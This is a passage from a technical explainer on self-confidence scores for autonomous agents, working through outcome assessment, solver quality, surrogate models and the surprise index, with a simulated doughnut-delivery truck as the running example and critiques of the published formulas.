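Past experience comes from real runs, so it can expose errors that the simulations miss. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that past experience might sometimes override the scores for the model and the solver. Suppose the truck predicts a 90 percent chance of success on a route where it has lost its cargo on eight of the last ten runs. If the prediction were right and the runs were independent, the chance of so many failures would be less than one in a million. High scores on the other factors would not justify sending the truck.

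### Combining the scores

The simplest way to present the factors is to report each one separately, as Israelsen and colleagues did in earlier work with outcome assessment and solver quality. Separate scores keep the cause of a problem visible, but the dispatcher has more to read and has to know that a low solver score changes what the outcome score means.

Israelsen and Ahmed describe a compromise in which the user first sees a total score and can then break it down as needed. McGinley and Ahmed designed a prototype that works similarly for the supervisor of a lunar rover. The supervisor could see the predicted distribution of rewards behind the scores before deciding whether to send the rover.

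A total score needs a rule for combining the factors, and a plain average is a poor one. Suppose engineers have converted all five factors to a scale from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (full confidence), and five trucks report these scores:

| Truck | Intent | Model | Solver | Outcome | Past | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the address | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Easy map, unfinished policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
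| No way past the gang, best policy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| First run on an easy map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No serious weakness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The truck that misread the address will drive safely to the wrong customer, but it has the same average score as the truck with no serious weakness. High scores on four factors cannot make up for a complete failure on the fifth. The average also counts the unfinished policy twice, because an unfinished policy lowers both the solver score and the outcome score. As a result, the truck that needs only more computing time gets a lower average than the one with no way past the gang.

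Giving the factors different weights does not solve the problem. To bring the average for the truck with the wrong address below 0.2, an engineer would have to give intent alignment a weight of more than 0.8, and the other factors would then have little effect on the total. Multiplying the scores would give that truck a total of zero, because its intent alignment score is zero, but it would still count a solver fault twice. For example, if a mediocre policy reduced both the solver and outcome scores to 0.5, their product would be 0.25.

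Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the lowest score as another simple option. It correctly flags the first three trucks in the table, but it is zero for all of them, so the dispatcher also needs to know which factor it came from. This rule also penalizes new tasks. The truck on its first run gets only 0.5 because it has no experience, and it would get 0.5 on every new map, however easy.

They also mention that a worst-case rule could account for the one-way dependence between factors, but they don't specify one. A builder could check intent alignment, model validity, solver quality and outcome assessment in that order and report the first that falls short of its standard. Under this rule, the builder would report solver quality for the unfinished policy and outcome assessment for the truck with no way past the gang. The builder could also show past experience next to the result, marked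 as good, bad or absent.

Comparing each factor with its own standard also avoids a problem with the published scales. The outcome score runs from −1 to +1, but the solver score runs from 0 to 2, and a solver that matches the trusted reference solver scores 1. If an engineer shifts the solver scale to run from −1 to +1, that solver scores 0. In a truck with an outcome score of 0.6, the solver would then count as the worst factor, even if the reference solver were optimal. Israelsen and Ahmed allow the scales to differ as long as it is clear which direction means more confidence, which is enough for reporting the factors separately but not for taking their average or minimum.

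An engineer with enough records could instead fit a function that predicts the probability of success from all the scores, and an evaluator could test whether that probability is calibrated. This would take a lot of data. Even if each of the five scores could only be high or low, there would be 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so 30 deliveries for each would come to 960, and some combinations would hardly ever occur. The probability would also hide the cause of the doubt, however well calibrated it was. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) objects to single scores in general on these grounds, because they can flag a risky result but often don't show why it is risky or the right way to recover.

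Factors can also be used together without being combined into a total. During a run, the truck can check its model's validity by measuring how surprising the gang's movements are under that model, and recompute the outcome score only when they become very surprising. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir used this method for mobile robots that explore changing environments, according to Israelsen and colleagues. It saves computing time by avoiding unnecessary outcome simulations. But if the truck reruns the simulations with the same model, the new score will account for the gang's new position and not its new habits.

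Israelsen and colleagues describe the overall score as "largely notional". Outcome assessment and solver quality are still the only factors with detailed implementations in the 2025 paper. When developing them, the researchers assumed that the other three factors were ideal, as if the truck had understood the request perfectly and had a perfect model. High scores on both therefore mean the truck has a good plan for the task as its model describes it. A builder who adopts only these two scores should mark the other three factors "not assessed", so that the dispatcher doesn't assume somebody has checked them.

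## Scoring the likely outcomes against the user's standard

Outcome assessment turns the results of simulated runs into a score between −1 and +1. Matthew Aitken proposed the calculation in 2016, and Israelsen and colleagues later explained and extended it. It has five steps:

1. Choose an outcome that matters to the user and express it as a number, Z, with higher numbers for better results. For the truck, this could be the total reward on a delivery.
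2. Set the standard, z*, which is the lowest value of Z that the user will accept.
3. Simulate the policy many times and record Z for each run.
4. Work out how far the runs exceed z* on average and how far they fall short of it.
5. Convert the comparison to a scale from −1 (no confidence) to +1 (full confidence).

A person has to make the first two choices, but software can do the rest for each new delivery once the truck has a policy to simulate.

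### Why the planner's expected reward is not enough

The planner has already calculated the value of the starting state, which is an average of discounted future rewards. An average doesn't show how much the results vary, so the method runs extra simulations instead of simply comparing this value with a minimum. Suppose one truck earns 100 points on every delivery, while another earns 1,200 on half its deliveries and loses 1,000 on the rest. Both average 100 points, but if the dispatcher requires at least zero points on each delivery, the second truck fails half the time.

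The planner's rewards may also be a poor guide to what the user wants, because designers adjust them until the system behaves well. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, a simulated aircraft earns 10 points for each target it visits and loses 0.01 points for each time step at ground level. On a 60-step mission, a crash can reduce the score by at most 0.6 points, so an aircraft that visited one target and crashed would score far higher than one that flew safely and visited none. These rewards may still produce sensible flying, since a crashed aircraft can't visit more targets, but few supervisors would accept the total as a measure of how well the mission went.

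Israelsen and colleagues therefore score the outcomes with a separate function, called a meta-utility, that describes how much the evaluator values the gap between the results and the standard. The planner doesn't try to maximise it, so an evaluator can choose it after the policy exists and change it without affecting how the truck drives. The researchers want policies with a higher value for the planner to have a higher meta-utility too. They also want the function to weigh risks roughly as people do, so that users can make sense of the result.

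One candidate is cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain prospects. According to the theory, people measure gains and losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give extreme results more weight than their probabilities justify. One curve converts each gain or loss into a perceived value, and another adjusts the probabilities. Estimating both curves for each user would be difficult. Israelsen and colleagues instead chose a simpler measure that financial analysts use to compare investments.

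### From partial moments to a score

The measure uses two averages, called partial moments. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which runs exceed the standard, with runs below it counted as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs above the standard counted as zero. If E stands for the average over all runs, the formulas are

UPM = E[max(Z − z*, 0)]

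LPM = E[max(z* − Z, 0)]

Score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

Suppose a delivery is equally likely to earn −5 or 25 points, and the standard is zero. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or 0.67. Other deliveries give these scores:

| Possible results | Standard | UPM | LPM | Chance of meeting the standard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or 25, equally likely | 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.67 |
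| +1,200 (45%) or −1,500 (55%) | 0 | 540 | 825 | 45% | −0.21 |
| +1,200 (45%) or −1,500 (55%) | 500 | 315 | 1,100 | 45% | −0.55 |
| +100 (99%) or −1,000 (1%) | 0 | 99 | 10 | 99% | 0.82 |
| Always +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Always +1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

There is a simpler way to write the score. On any run, either the excess or the shortfall is zero. The excess minus the shortfall is therefore the margin, Z − z*, and the two added together are the size of the margin regardless of its sign. This means that the score equals the mean margin divided by the mean absolute margin:

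Score = E[Z − z*] / E|Z − z*|

The score is therefore positive exactly when the average result is better than the standard. Israelsen and Ahmed explain its sign by how much of the probability lies on each side of the standard, but the sign also depends on how far the results are from the standard. A delivery with a 30 percent chance of +1,000 and a 70 percent chance of −100 scores 0.62 against a standard of zero, although it usually falls below that standard.

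The score is not a probability, even if it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The first delivery in the table would have a rescaled score of 0.83 but has a 50 percent chance of success. The second and third rows have the same chance of success because no result falls between 0 and 500, but the higher standard makes every success smaller and every failure larger.

Any sure success scores 1, even if the truck always beats the standard by only one point. Israelsen and colleagues, however, interpret a score of 1 as certainty that the agent will greatly exceed the standard. Because the score ignores the margin of a sure success, it also doesn't always satisfy their first requirement for a meta-utility. The delivery with a 1 percent chance of disaster averages 89 points, so a planner that maximises the average would choose it over a sure gain of one point, but the score ranks the sure gain higher.

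The published formula also raises both partial moments to a power, k, which makes the scale steeper. The scores in the table use k = 1. With k = 2, the first delivery's score rises from 0.67 to 0.92 although the predicted results are the same, so two systems' scores are comparable only if both use the same k.

### Rare disasters

Suppose +100 in the fourth row is an ordinary delivery and −1,000 is the loss of the truck. The score of 0.82 gives the dispatcher little warning that the truck could be lost, because the loss is so unlikely that it adds only ten points to the LPM.

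A small simulation may miss the disaster. With 25 runs, the chance that it never occurs, giving a score of 1, is 78 percent. With 1,000 runs, it will usually occur between 4 and 16 times, giving scores from 0.92 to 0.72. An engineer who expects rare but severe failures therefore needs many more runs than one who only wants to know the typical result.

The general form of the partial moments raises each margin to a power, α, before averaging. The formulas above use α = 1. With α = 2, large margins count for much more, and the score for this delivery falls from 0.82 to about −0.01. With α = 0, the size of the margin doesn't matter. The ratio of UPM to LPM is then the odds of success, and the score is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of success. For this delivery, the score is then 0.98. Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 because average gains and losses are easier for users to understand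 than squared ones.

Prospect theory would also give the disaster more weight. Suppose the dispatcher feels losses twice as strongly as gains and treats a 1 percent chance as 5 percent. Her perceived gain is 0.95 × 100 = 95 points and her perceived loss is 2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 100, so the same scoring formula gives −0.03. A dispatcher with different attitudes to risk would get a different score. A simpler safeguard is to report the probability of losing the truck separately and set a limit for it.

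Israelsen and colleagues use the name "Omega ratio" for the ratio with α = 0, but in finance it normally means the ratio with α = 1, which is the average gain above a threshold divided by the average loss below it. The usual finance formula contains only cumulative probabilities, which may explain why the two are confused, but it adds them up over all possible results and so takes the sizes of the gains and losses into account. For the delivery that earns −5 or 25, the ratio with α = 0 is 1 and the finance ratio is 5, so an engineer who used a standard finance library to compute the odds of success would get the wrong number.

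### Choosing the standard

A dispatcher is more likely to think in deadlines than in points. With the truck's usual rewards, a safe run of n steps earns 1,000 − 100n points, so "arrive within ten steps" means z* = 0 and "within six steps" means z* = 400. As the aircraft researchers point out, users can set such thresholds only if they know the reward function. It is better to ask the dispatcher for a deadline and have the software convert it to z*.

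Some standards can't be expressed as a minimum point total. For example, the dispatcher might not mind how long the delivery takes, provided the gang never catches the truck. A safe run of 24 steps earns −1,400 points, while a run that ends in capture after three steps earns −1,300, so any minimum low enough to allow the safe run would also allow the capture.

Even when the conversion works, the score can depend heavily on the exact value the engineer chooses for z*. The two routes described earlier both succeed on 95 percent of runs, one in exactly ten steps and the other in six. If the failed runs end in capture at −1,300 points and z* = 0, the six-step route scores 0.71. The ten-step route scores −1, the lowest possible score, because its successful runs have no margin above z* and so add nothing to the UPM.

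A ten-step run earns 0 points and an eleven-step run earns −100, so the first meets and the second misses any standard z* above −100 and no higher than 0. If the engineer puts z* just above −100, the ten-step route scores 0.23 and the six-step route 0.78. The route with more margin scores higher, but the size of its advantage depends on where the engineer puts z*, even though every value in that range represents the same dispatcher's deadline. The engineer should fix a rule for placing z* between the possible results, such as halfway, and use it for every delivery. At the halfway point, −50, the ten-step route scores −0.14 despite its 95 percent success rate.

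The general formula also allows separate thresholds for gains and losses. For instance, the evaluator could count gains only above 200 points and losses only below zero, so results in between affect neither partial moment. This suits a user who considers some results tolerable but not good.

An evaluator who isn't sure what to require can calculate the score for a range of standards and plot the results. Israelsen and colleagues call this plot a confidence profile. McGinley and Ahmed's prototype for a lunar rover shows several thresholds on the outcome distribution, so the supervisor can see how each would change the reported confidence. An overlay on the rover's map links the reward totals to likely drives.

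As the standard rises, the score can only fall or stay the same, and it crosses zero when the standard equals the average result. For the delivery with a 45 percent chance of +1,200 points and a 55 percent chance of −1,500, that average is −285. Since an evaluator can always improve a poor score by lowering the standard, the dispatcher should decide what she needs before she looks at the profile.

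### Three road maps

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on three versions of the doughnut delivery, each with an easier road map than the last. They used value iteration to find an optimal policy for each map, simulated each policy 1,000 times, and compared the undiscounted total rewards with a standard of zero.

On the hardest map, the truck could not reach its destination without being caught. Every total was below zero, so the score was −1. The second map gave the truck a better chance of escape but few paths to the destination, and success depended on the gang moving the right way. The score was still negative. The third map had several escape routes and several paths to the destination, and the score was positive.

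The scores therefore rise as the maps get easier, as they should. This is a modest test, because the maps differ so much that the average reward or the probability of success would probably have ranked them the same way. The policies were optimal, so the low scores came from the maps and not from an unfinished policy. Israelsen and colleagues described the score in 2018 as a second-order measure of uncertainty because it uses the whole outcome distribution, but it doesn't include doubt about the distribution itself.

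Israelsen and colleagues note a further problem with using total reward. A truck that keeps evading the gang without reaching its destination loses points at every step, so the optimal policy takes risks to arrive quickly. The score then reflects the truck's ability to deliver fast much more than its ability to stay safe. If designers removed the time penalty, the same total would mean something different, and they would have to choose a new standard.

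### Ranking outcomes instead of adding up rewards

Generalized outcome assessment avoids this problem by ranking the possible results directly. *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a simulated aircraft that had to hold its altitude and keep its sensor on a single target zone.

The evaluator sorts the results into classes, numbers them from worst to best, and chooses the lowest acceptable class as z*. If P(z) is the share of simulated runs in class z, the partial moments are

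UPM = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z), for classes at or above z*

LPM = Σ (z* − z) P(z), for classes below z*

The conversion to a score is the same as before. The extra 1 in the UPM means that runs that only just meet the standard are counted, unlike in the earlier formula.

Suppose a delivery has a 0.2 probability of failing (class 1), 0.3 of arriving late (class 2) and 0.5 of arriving on time (class 3). If a late delivery is acceptable, z* is 2. The UPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 and the LPM is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. Their ratio is 6.5, and the score is 0.73. If the delivery has to be on time, z* is 3, the UPM is 0.5, and the LPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The ratio falls to 0.71 and the score to −0.17.

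A class can combine several outcomes. A dispatcher who cares most about safety could rank the results, from worst to best, as captured, still on the road, arrived late and arrived on time. Every safe run would then rank above every capture, which was impossible with a minimum reward. The evaluator can also score outcomes separately, such as one score for safety and another for punctuality.

The method still involves an arbitrary choice, because it treats every step up the ranking as equally important. Suppose the evaluator divides the on-time deliveries into "on time" and "early", with a probability of 0.25 each. Under the strict standard, the UPM rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the score rises from −0.17 to 0.03, even though the truck drives exactly as before. Evaluators should therefore fix the classes in advance and use the same ones for every system they compare.

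With only two classes, success and failure, the score becomes 2p − 1, as it does with α = 0. A user can convert this score back into p, the probability of success, and an evaluator can check its accuracy with standard tools such as the Brier score. Israelsen and colleagues report that Acharya, Russell and Ahmed used the α = 0 version to assess long-range forecasts of success and failure by agents with learned models.

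### A learning-based aircraft

The 2025 aircraft study applied generalized outcome assessment to a system that learns its model of the world. The aircraft was a simulated fixed-wing drone with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the aircraft's next state from its current state and action, using 40,000 one-minute flights with random control movements. At every time step, the planner used the network to predict the results of different action sequences, then carried out the first action of the best one.

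In a 60-second mission, the aircraft had to visit as many of six targets as it could by passing within 25 metres of them. The researchers simulated 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 metres per second. They scored three outcomes separately: the battery charge left at the end, the time to the first target and the number of targets visited. They treated each percentage point of charge, each second and each number of targets as a separate class.

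| Outcome | Calm air: mean (standard deviation) | Wind: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

The scores depended on the user's standard as well as the wind. In both calm air and wind, the score was above 0.5 if the user required at least 10 percent of the battery charge to remain and below −0.5 if the user required at least 70 percent. Between these levels, the score was always higher in calm air. At 40 percent, the researchers labeled the score "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind.

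In calm air, the aircraft almost always visited exactly three targets, so it scored 1 for a standard of three and −1 for a standard of four. In wind, it visited anywhere from none to four, and its confidence in reaching three was about even. Its score for a standard of four was slightly higher than in calm air because the wind occasionally helped it reach a fourth target, but the label was still "very bad".

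One reported result is hard to reconcile with the formula. The researchers give a score of 1.0, in both conditions, for reaching the first target within any limit longer than 20 seconds. But they also report that in wind the aircraft might reach its first target only in the last few seconds, or visit no targets at all. If even one of the 25 flights missed the limit, the LPM would be above zero and the score below 1. For example, if 24 flights took 15 seconds and one took 55, the score for a 20-second limit would be about 0.61. The published 1.0 for windy flights is therefore approximate at best.

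The labels can also mislead. According to the researchers, "very good", which covers scores above 0.5, indicates high certainty of success. But an aircraft that visits six targets on half its flights and two on the rest would score 0.6 against a standard of at least three targets, though its chance of meeting that standard is only 50 percent. The bands for "bad" and "fair" also overlap. "Bad" runs from −0.5 to −0.1 in one passage and "fair" from −0.2 to 0.2 in another, so a score of −0.15 could have either label.

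The experiment shows that the score responds to both the average result and its spread. As the standard rose, the score fell gradually for the windy flights but went straight from 1 to −1 for the calm ones. The researchers didn't compare the scores with a separate set of flights, so the experiment doesn't show whether they predict later performance. The scored flights also took place in the simulator itself, where the learned network chose the actions. Errors in the network's predictions could therefore affect how well the aircraft flew but couldn't make the assessment wrong. On a real aircraft, the score would have to come from a model that may not match the actual wind.

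Twenty-five flights are also too few for a strong claim of reliability. If all 25 meet the standard, the score is 1, but the true failure rate under the same conditions could plausibly be as high as 11 percent. Running more flights takes longer, and simulating a set already took about 47 seconds on a laptop, while calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. That delay may be acceptable before take-off, but conditions can change during a mission, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover while it waits for a new score.

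## Scoring the quality of the planner

A planner that is short of time or memory usually returns a policy that is worse than the optimal one. FaMSeC's solver quality score estimates how much worse. Comparing the two policies directly isn't possible, because engineers use approximate planners when they can't compute the optimal policy in the time available.

Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the truck's planner, which they call the candidate solver, with a trusted solver that is good but not necessarily perfect. They point out that people can often judge their own limits reasonably well without knowing the best possible way to do a task. The trusted solver can be any algorithm that uses more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on the road.

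The truck can't wait for the trusted solver either, so most of the work happens in advance on a larger computer:

1. Choose a trusted solver, such as a tree search that looks many moves ahead.
2. Generate a varied set of training tasks, such as road networks of different sizes, and solve each with the trusted solver.
3. Simulate each of the resulting policies many times and record the total rewards.
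4. Train a model to predict the distribution of those totals from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. This is the surrogate model, which stands in for the trusted solver.
5. Before a real delivery, run the candidate solver on the task, simulate its policy, and compare its totals with the surrogate's prediction.

The surrogate is adapted from empirical hardness models, which predict an algorithm's running time on a new problem from its running times on earlier ones. The surrogate predicts rewards instead of running times.

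The fifth step is the only one that uses the truck's own computing time, and it can use a lot. A tree search plans again at every move. If it runs 1,000 internal simulations per move, a ten-move delivery needs 10,000 of them, and simulating that delivery 1,000 times needs ten million. An engineer can reduce this number by storing the chosen action for each state, since the small network has only 169 states. Value iteration avoids this repeated planning because its policy is already a table of actions.

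### What to compare

Solvers can represent the same task very differently, so some comparisons between them don't work. An engineer can't compare two solvers' values across all states if one is a tree search, because it gives values only to the states it reaches. The share of states that a policy covers is also a poor measure of its quality, since value iteration stopped before it converges gives a policy that covers every state but may still perform badly.

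Israelsen and colleagues settled on total reward in 2018 because a program can simulate a policy from any solver and add up its rewards.

### From two distributions to one score

The calculation describes each set of totals by its mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, as if the totals followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). It then uses the Hellinger distance, H, to measure how different the two distributions are. H is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With T for the trusted solver and C for the candidate, the squared distance between two normal distributions is

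H² = 1 − √(2σ_T σ_C / (σ_T² + σ_C²)) × exp(−(μ_C − μ_T)² / (4(σ_T² + σ_C²)))

The distance doesn't show which solver is better, or whether the difference matters. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of two solvers that average 1 and 2 points with almost no variation. Their distributions hardly overlap, so H is close to 1. But if rewards on other tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000, a gap of one point is trivial. The score therefore also uses the gap between the means as a fraction of the global reward range, where r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest total rewards in the surrogate's training data:

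f = |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L)

The remaining steps add a sign, which is positive if the candidate has the higher mean, and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 2:

M = sgn(μ_C − μ_T) × f^κ × H

Score = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

A score of 1 means that the candidate performs as well as the trusted solver, a score near 0 that it is much worse, and a score near 2 that it is much better. Israelsen and colleagues set the exponent κ to 0.5 because this gave sensible results, and suggested user studies to find a better value. With κ = 0.5, the size of M is √(f × H²).

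Suppose the surrogate predicts that the trusted solver would average 1,000 points on a delivery, with a standard deviation of 400. The candidate's simulated runs average 600 points, with a standard deviation of 500, and the global reward range is 4,000 points.

- H² = 1 − 0.988 × 0.907 = 0.104, so H = 0.323.
- f = 400 / 4,000 = 0.1.
- M = −√0.1 × 0.323 = −0.102.
- Score = 2 / (1 + exp(0.51)) = 0.75.

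The same two solvers would score 0.33 with a reward range of 400 points and 0.92 with a range of 40,000. Because the range depends on the most extreme totals in the training data, one outlying run can change every score. If it doubled the range in the example to 8,000, the score would rise from 0.75 to 0.82. Engineers should set the range once and keep it when they retrain the surrogate.

### Errors in the published formulas

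The formulas above differ from both published versions, which contain mistakes.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference that sets the sign | μ_C − μ_T | μ_T − μ_C | μ_C − μ_T |
| Gap used in f | Signed | Absolute | Absolute |
| Exponent in the last step | −M/5 | −M/5 | −5M |
| Score in the example | Undefined | 1.01 | 0.75 |

The 2018 version has the right sign but omits the absolute value in f. When the candidate is worse, f is negative and has no real square root. Israelsen and colleagues corrected this in 2025 but reversed the difference between the means, so a worse candidate now scores above 1. This contradicts their description, in which a score near 0 means the candidate is much less competent. It also contradicts their table of made-up examples, where a candidate with a lower mean than the trusted solver scores 0.667.

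Both versions divide M by 5, which keeps the score away from its limits when M is near −1 or +1, although the division is supposed to bring it close to them. If both means lie within the training range, M stays between −1 and +1, and the printed formula gives only scores between 0.90 and 1.10. In the same table, a candidate scores 1.351 with a global reward range of 5, which Israelsen and colleagues call relatively large. The printed formula would give that score only if the two means were at least 67 points apart. With −5M, the gap could be as small as about 0.11.

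The 2025 paper's general formula, which covers distributions of any shape, gives the squared distance but labels it H. Using the squared distance (0.104) instead of the distance (0.323) in the example would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.92. The paper also says that the surrogate predicts the "standard error" of the reward, although the formula requires the standard deviation. The standard error measures the precision of an average and shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 1,000 runs per solver, using standard errors in the example would reduce the score from 0.75 to 0.34.

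### What the score leaves out

The score is 1 whenever the two reward distributions have equal means, because f is then zero and cancels the distance. Israelsen and colleagues say that a score of 1 means the distributions are identical, but they can differ. For example, one solver might earn 1,000 points on half its runs and lose 1,000 on the rest, while another might earn about 333 points on 90 percent of its runs and lose 3,000 on the others. Both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1,000. If success means earning more than zero points, the first solver succeeds on half its runs and the second on 90 percent, but each would score 1 against the other.

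Rewards with two peaks like these are common in the delivery task, where the truck either arrives or gets caught. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation can fit poorly here, and suggest comparing histograms when more detail is needed. For these two solvers, histograms would correctly show no overlap, giving H = 1, but the score would still be 1 because the means are equal. The surrogate would also have to predict a whole histogram for the trusted solver instead of two numbers.

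The score doesn't treat risk consistently either. If the candidate's standard deviation in the worked example rose from 500 to 1,500, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.59, which seems reasonable. But if its mean were 1,400 instead of 600, the same increase would raise its score from 1.25 to 1.41. Greater spread generally makes the distributions more different, and the formula counts any difference in favour of the solver with the higher mean. A builder should therefore show both solvers' means and success rates next to the score.

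### Search depth on two road maps

Israelsen and colleagues tested the score by varying the depth of a Monte Carlo tree search, which is how many moves ahead it looks. The truck gained 2,000 points on arrival, lost 2,000 if the gang caught it, and lost 200 for each step on the road. In these tests they simulated the trusted solver directly, so errors in a surrogate could not affect the results.

On a map with 13 intersections, they tried every depth from 1 to 10 and used depth 9 as the trusted solver. Depths 1 to 3 scored much lower than depths 6 to 10, which scored close to 1, so looking more than six moves ahead helped the truck little on this map.

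On a map with 45 intersections, they tried depths from 1 to 28 in steps of three, with depth 25 as the trusted solver. Only depths 22 and 28 came close to matching it. Depths 7 and 10 scored very low, although similar depths had been good enough on the small map. An engineer who had tested the planner only on small maps would have had no warning of this, which is a good reason to score the solver on each new task.

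The depth-1 planner scored 0.83 on the larger map, well above the planners with depths from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that these deeper planners could predict enough of the danger to make the truck hesitate, and it lost points at every step. The depth-1 planner did not look far enough ahead for this to happen.

As in outcome assessment, total reward can rank a quick capture (here −2,600 points after three steps) above a long evasion (−4,000 after 20 steps), so a planner can raise its score by failing quickly. A score of 0.83 therefore does not mean that the depth-1 planner delivered 83 percent as many doughnuts as the trusted solver. An engineer can't tell from the published scores whether quick captures raised the planner's score, and would need the arrival and capture rates.

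Giving a planner less foresight does not always lower its score. On this map, reducing the depth from 10 to 1 raised the score, which correctly reflected the rewards. An engineer testing the score therefore cannot assume it is wrong just because it rises when the depth is reduced. Each test used only one map with fixed starting positions, so the depths are not a guide to other road networks.

### Choosing the trusted solver

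In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that the trusted solver only has to be a reference, and could be optimal or abysmal. Any reference is enough for ranking candidates, but a supervisor who takes a score of 1 to mean "good" needs a good reference. If the trusted solver gets the truck caught on every run, a candidate that does the same scores 1. By 2025 the researchers were asking for a solver that is "still fairly good".

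A score well above 1 can mean that the candidate is excellent or that the trusted solver, though good overall, handles this kind of task poorly. An engineer can find out which by running both solvers on the task and comparing their success rates. Israelsen and colleagues treat such scores as a useful warning about the trusted solver.

They also state that no candidate can score above 1 if the trusted solver is optimal. However, a candidate can score above 1 when the planner discounts future rewards, as it did in their experiments, because the score uses undiscounted totals. Suppose a truck can earn 100 points now or 150 points five steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9. After discounting, the later reward is worth only about 89 points, so the optimal policy takes the 100. A candidate that waited for the 150 would do worse on discounted reward but earn a higher total, so it would score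 above 1.

### How far to trust the surrogate

To train a surrogate, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341 of them. They dropped the others because the roads were too dense for people to read easily, or because the truck started too close to its destination or to the gang. Their trusted solver was a tree search of depth 3, which they judged best at handling the widest variety of deliveries with modest computing resources. They trained one small neural network to predict the mean reward and another to predict the reward's spread.

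The networks' only inputs were the number of intersections and the probability that a move goes as commanded. The surrogate therefore makes the same prediction for all 13-intersection maps that share that probability, even if the gang blocks the only road on one of them. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting distances and the road layout are probably relevant too.

This omission can give a good planner a low score. Suppose the trusted solver would average 1,200 points on an easy map and −400 on a hard one, but the surrogate predicts a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 900 for both. A candidate that exactly matches the trusted solver on each map, with a standard deviation of 400, should score 1 on both, but with a reward range of 4,000 it would score 1.52 on the easy map and 0.48 on the hard one. The solver score would then measure task difficulty, which outcome assessment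 is meant to measure.

One published check seems to show this effect. Israelsen and colleagues calculated the outcome and solver scores for the 341 networks and simulated one delivery on each. Deliveries succeeded more often when both scores were high, which they took as a sign that the scores work. But they report that the trusted solver planned every delivery, so with a perfect surrogate the solver score would have been close to 1 each time. The variation in the solver score must have come mostly from differences between maps that the surrogate missed.

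The surrogate's prediction error was high and did not fall much during training. It was similar on training and validation data, which suggests that the networks had not memorised their examples, but they may still have learned little. Comparing the surrogate with a rule that always predicts the average reward would show how much they had learned. Israelsen and colleagues argue that the rewards are very noisy and that the two solvers' distributions often differ so much that the error matters less. This argument works for a planner far worse than the reference, but the error could easily hide a modest shortfall.

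In two further experiments, they used a surrogate to score planners of depths 1 and 3 against a trusted solver of depth 8 on the small map. When moves went as commanded a quarter of the time, the depth-3 planner scored slightly above parity and the depth-1 planner moderately below it. When moves went as commanded three quarters of the time, the depth-3 planner scored slightly below parity and the depth-1 planner far below it. This is plausible because looking ahead is more useful when the truck usually goes where the planner sends it. In the second experiment they also varied how widely the tree search explores, and at one setting the depth-1 planner scored slightly above the trusted solver.

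These results are hard to interpret because the surrogate used to produce them differs from the one described in the training account. In that account, the trusted solver has a depth of 3, the penalty for each step is 200 points instead of 100, and the amount of exploration is fixed rather than an input. The experiments show that an engineer can carry out the whole procedure, but the tests without a surrogate are better evidence that the score tracks a planner's quality.

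A surrogate may also be given tasks unlike any in its training set. The 45-intersection map is larger than any of the 341 training networks, and in none of them did the gang start right next to the truck. A standard neural network still returns a prediction for such a task, without indicating that it may be unreliable. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues recommended using a surrogate that also reports its uncertainty, and they later suggested Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks, which are designed to do this. For a bakery's regular routes, an engineer can avoid the problem by running the trusted solver on each route overnight and storing the results.

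For other routes, the engineer can hold back some training tasks, run the trusted solver on them as if it were the candidate, and score its results against the surrogate's predictions. Every score should be close to 1. If the scores range from 0.6 to 1.4, a score of 0.75 on a real delivery is weak evidence of a poor plan.

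## Scoring the model, the user's intent and past experience

The outcome and solver scores start from a finished model of the task and compare simulated results with a standard or a stronger planner. Model validity, intent alignment and past experience concern how well the model represents the task, and there is rarely a reference to compare it with. For example, the dispatcher's true preferences aren't recorded anywhere. Israelsen and colleagues describe the choice of states, actions and rewards as a distillation of the user's intent and the designer's knowledge, which is harder to score than what a solver does afterwards.

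Model validity is the easiest of the three, because the truck's own observations become a reference once it starts driving.

### The surprise index

An engineer with logs of past deliveries can calculate how probable those logs are under the truck's model. The engineer then needs to compare that probability with those of other logs the model could have produced, because every long log is improbable. For example, the probability that ten moves in a row go exactly as commanded is below 3 percent (0.7¹⁰).

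The surprise index makes this comparison. It is the total probability of all the events that the model considers less likely than the observed one:

SI(e) = Σ P(e′), over all events e′ with P(e′) < P(e)

A low index means a surprising event, despite the name. Suppose the truck tries to go straight, and its model gives a probability of 0.7 to going straight, 0.2 to turning left by mistake and 0.1 to turning right.

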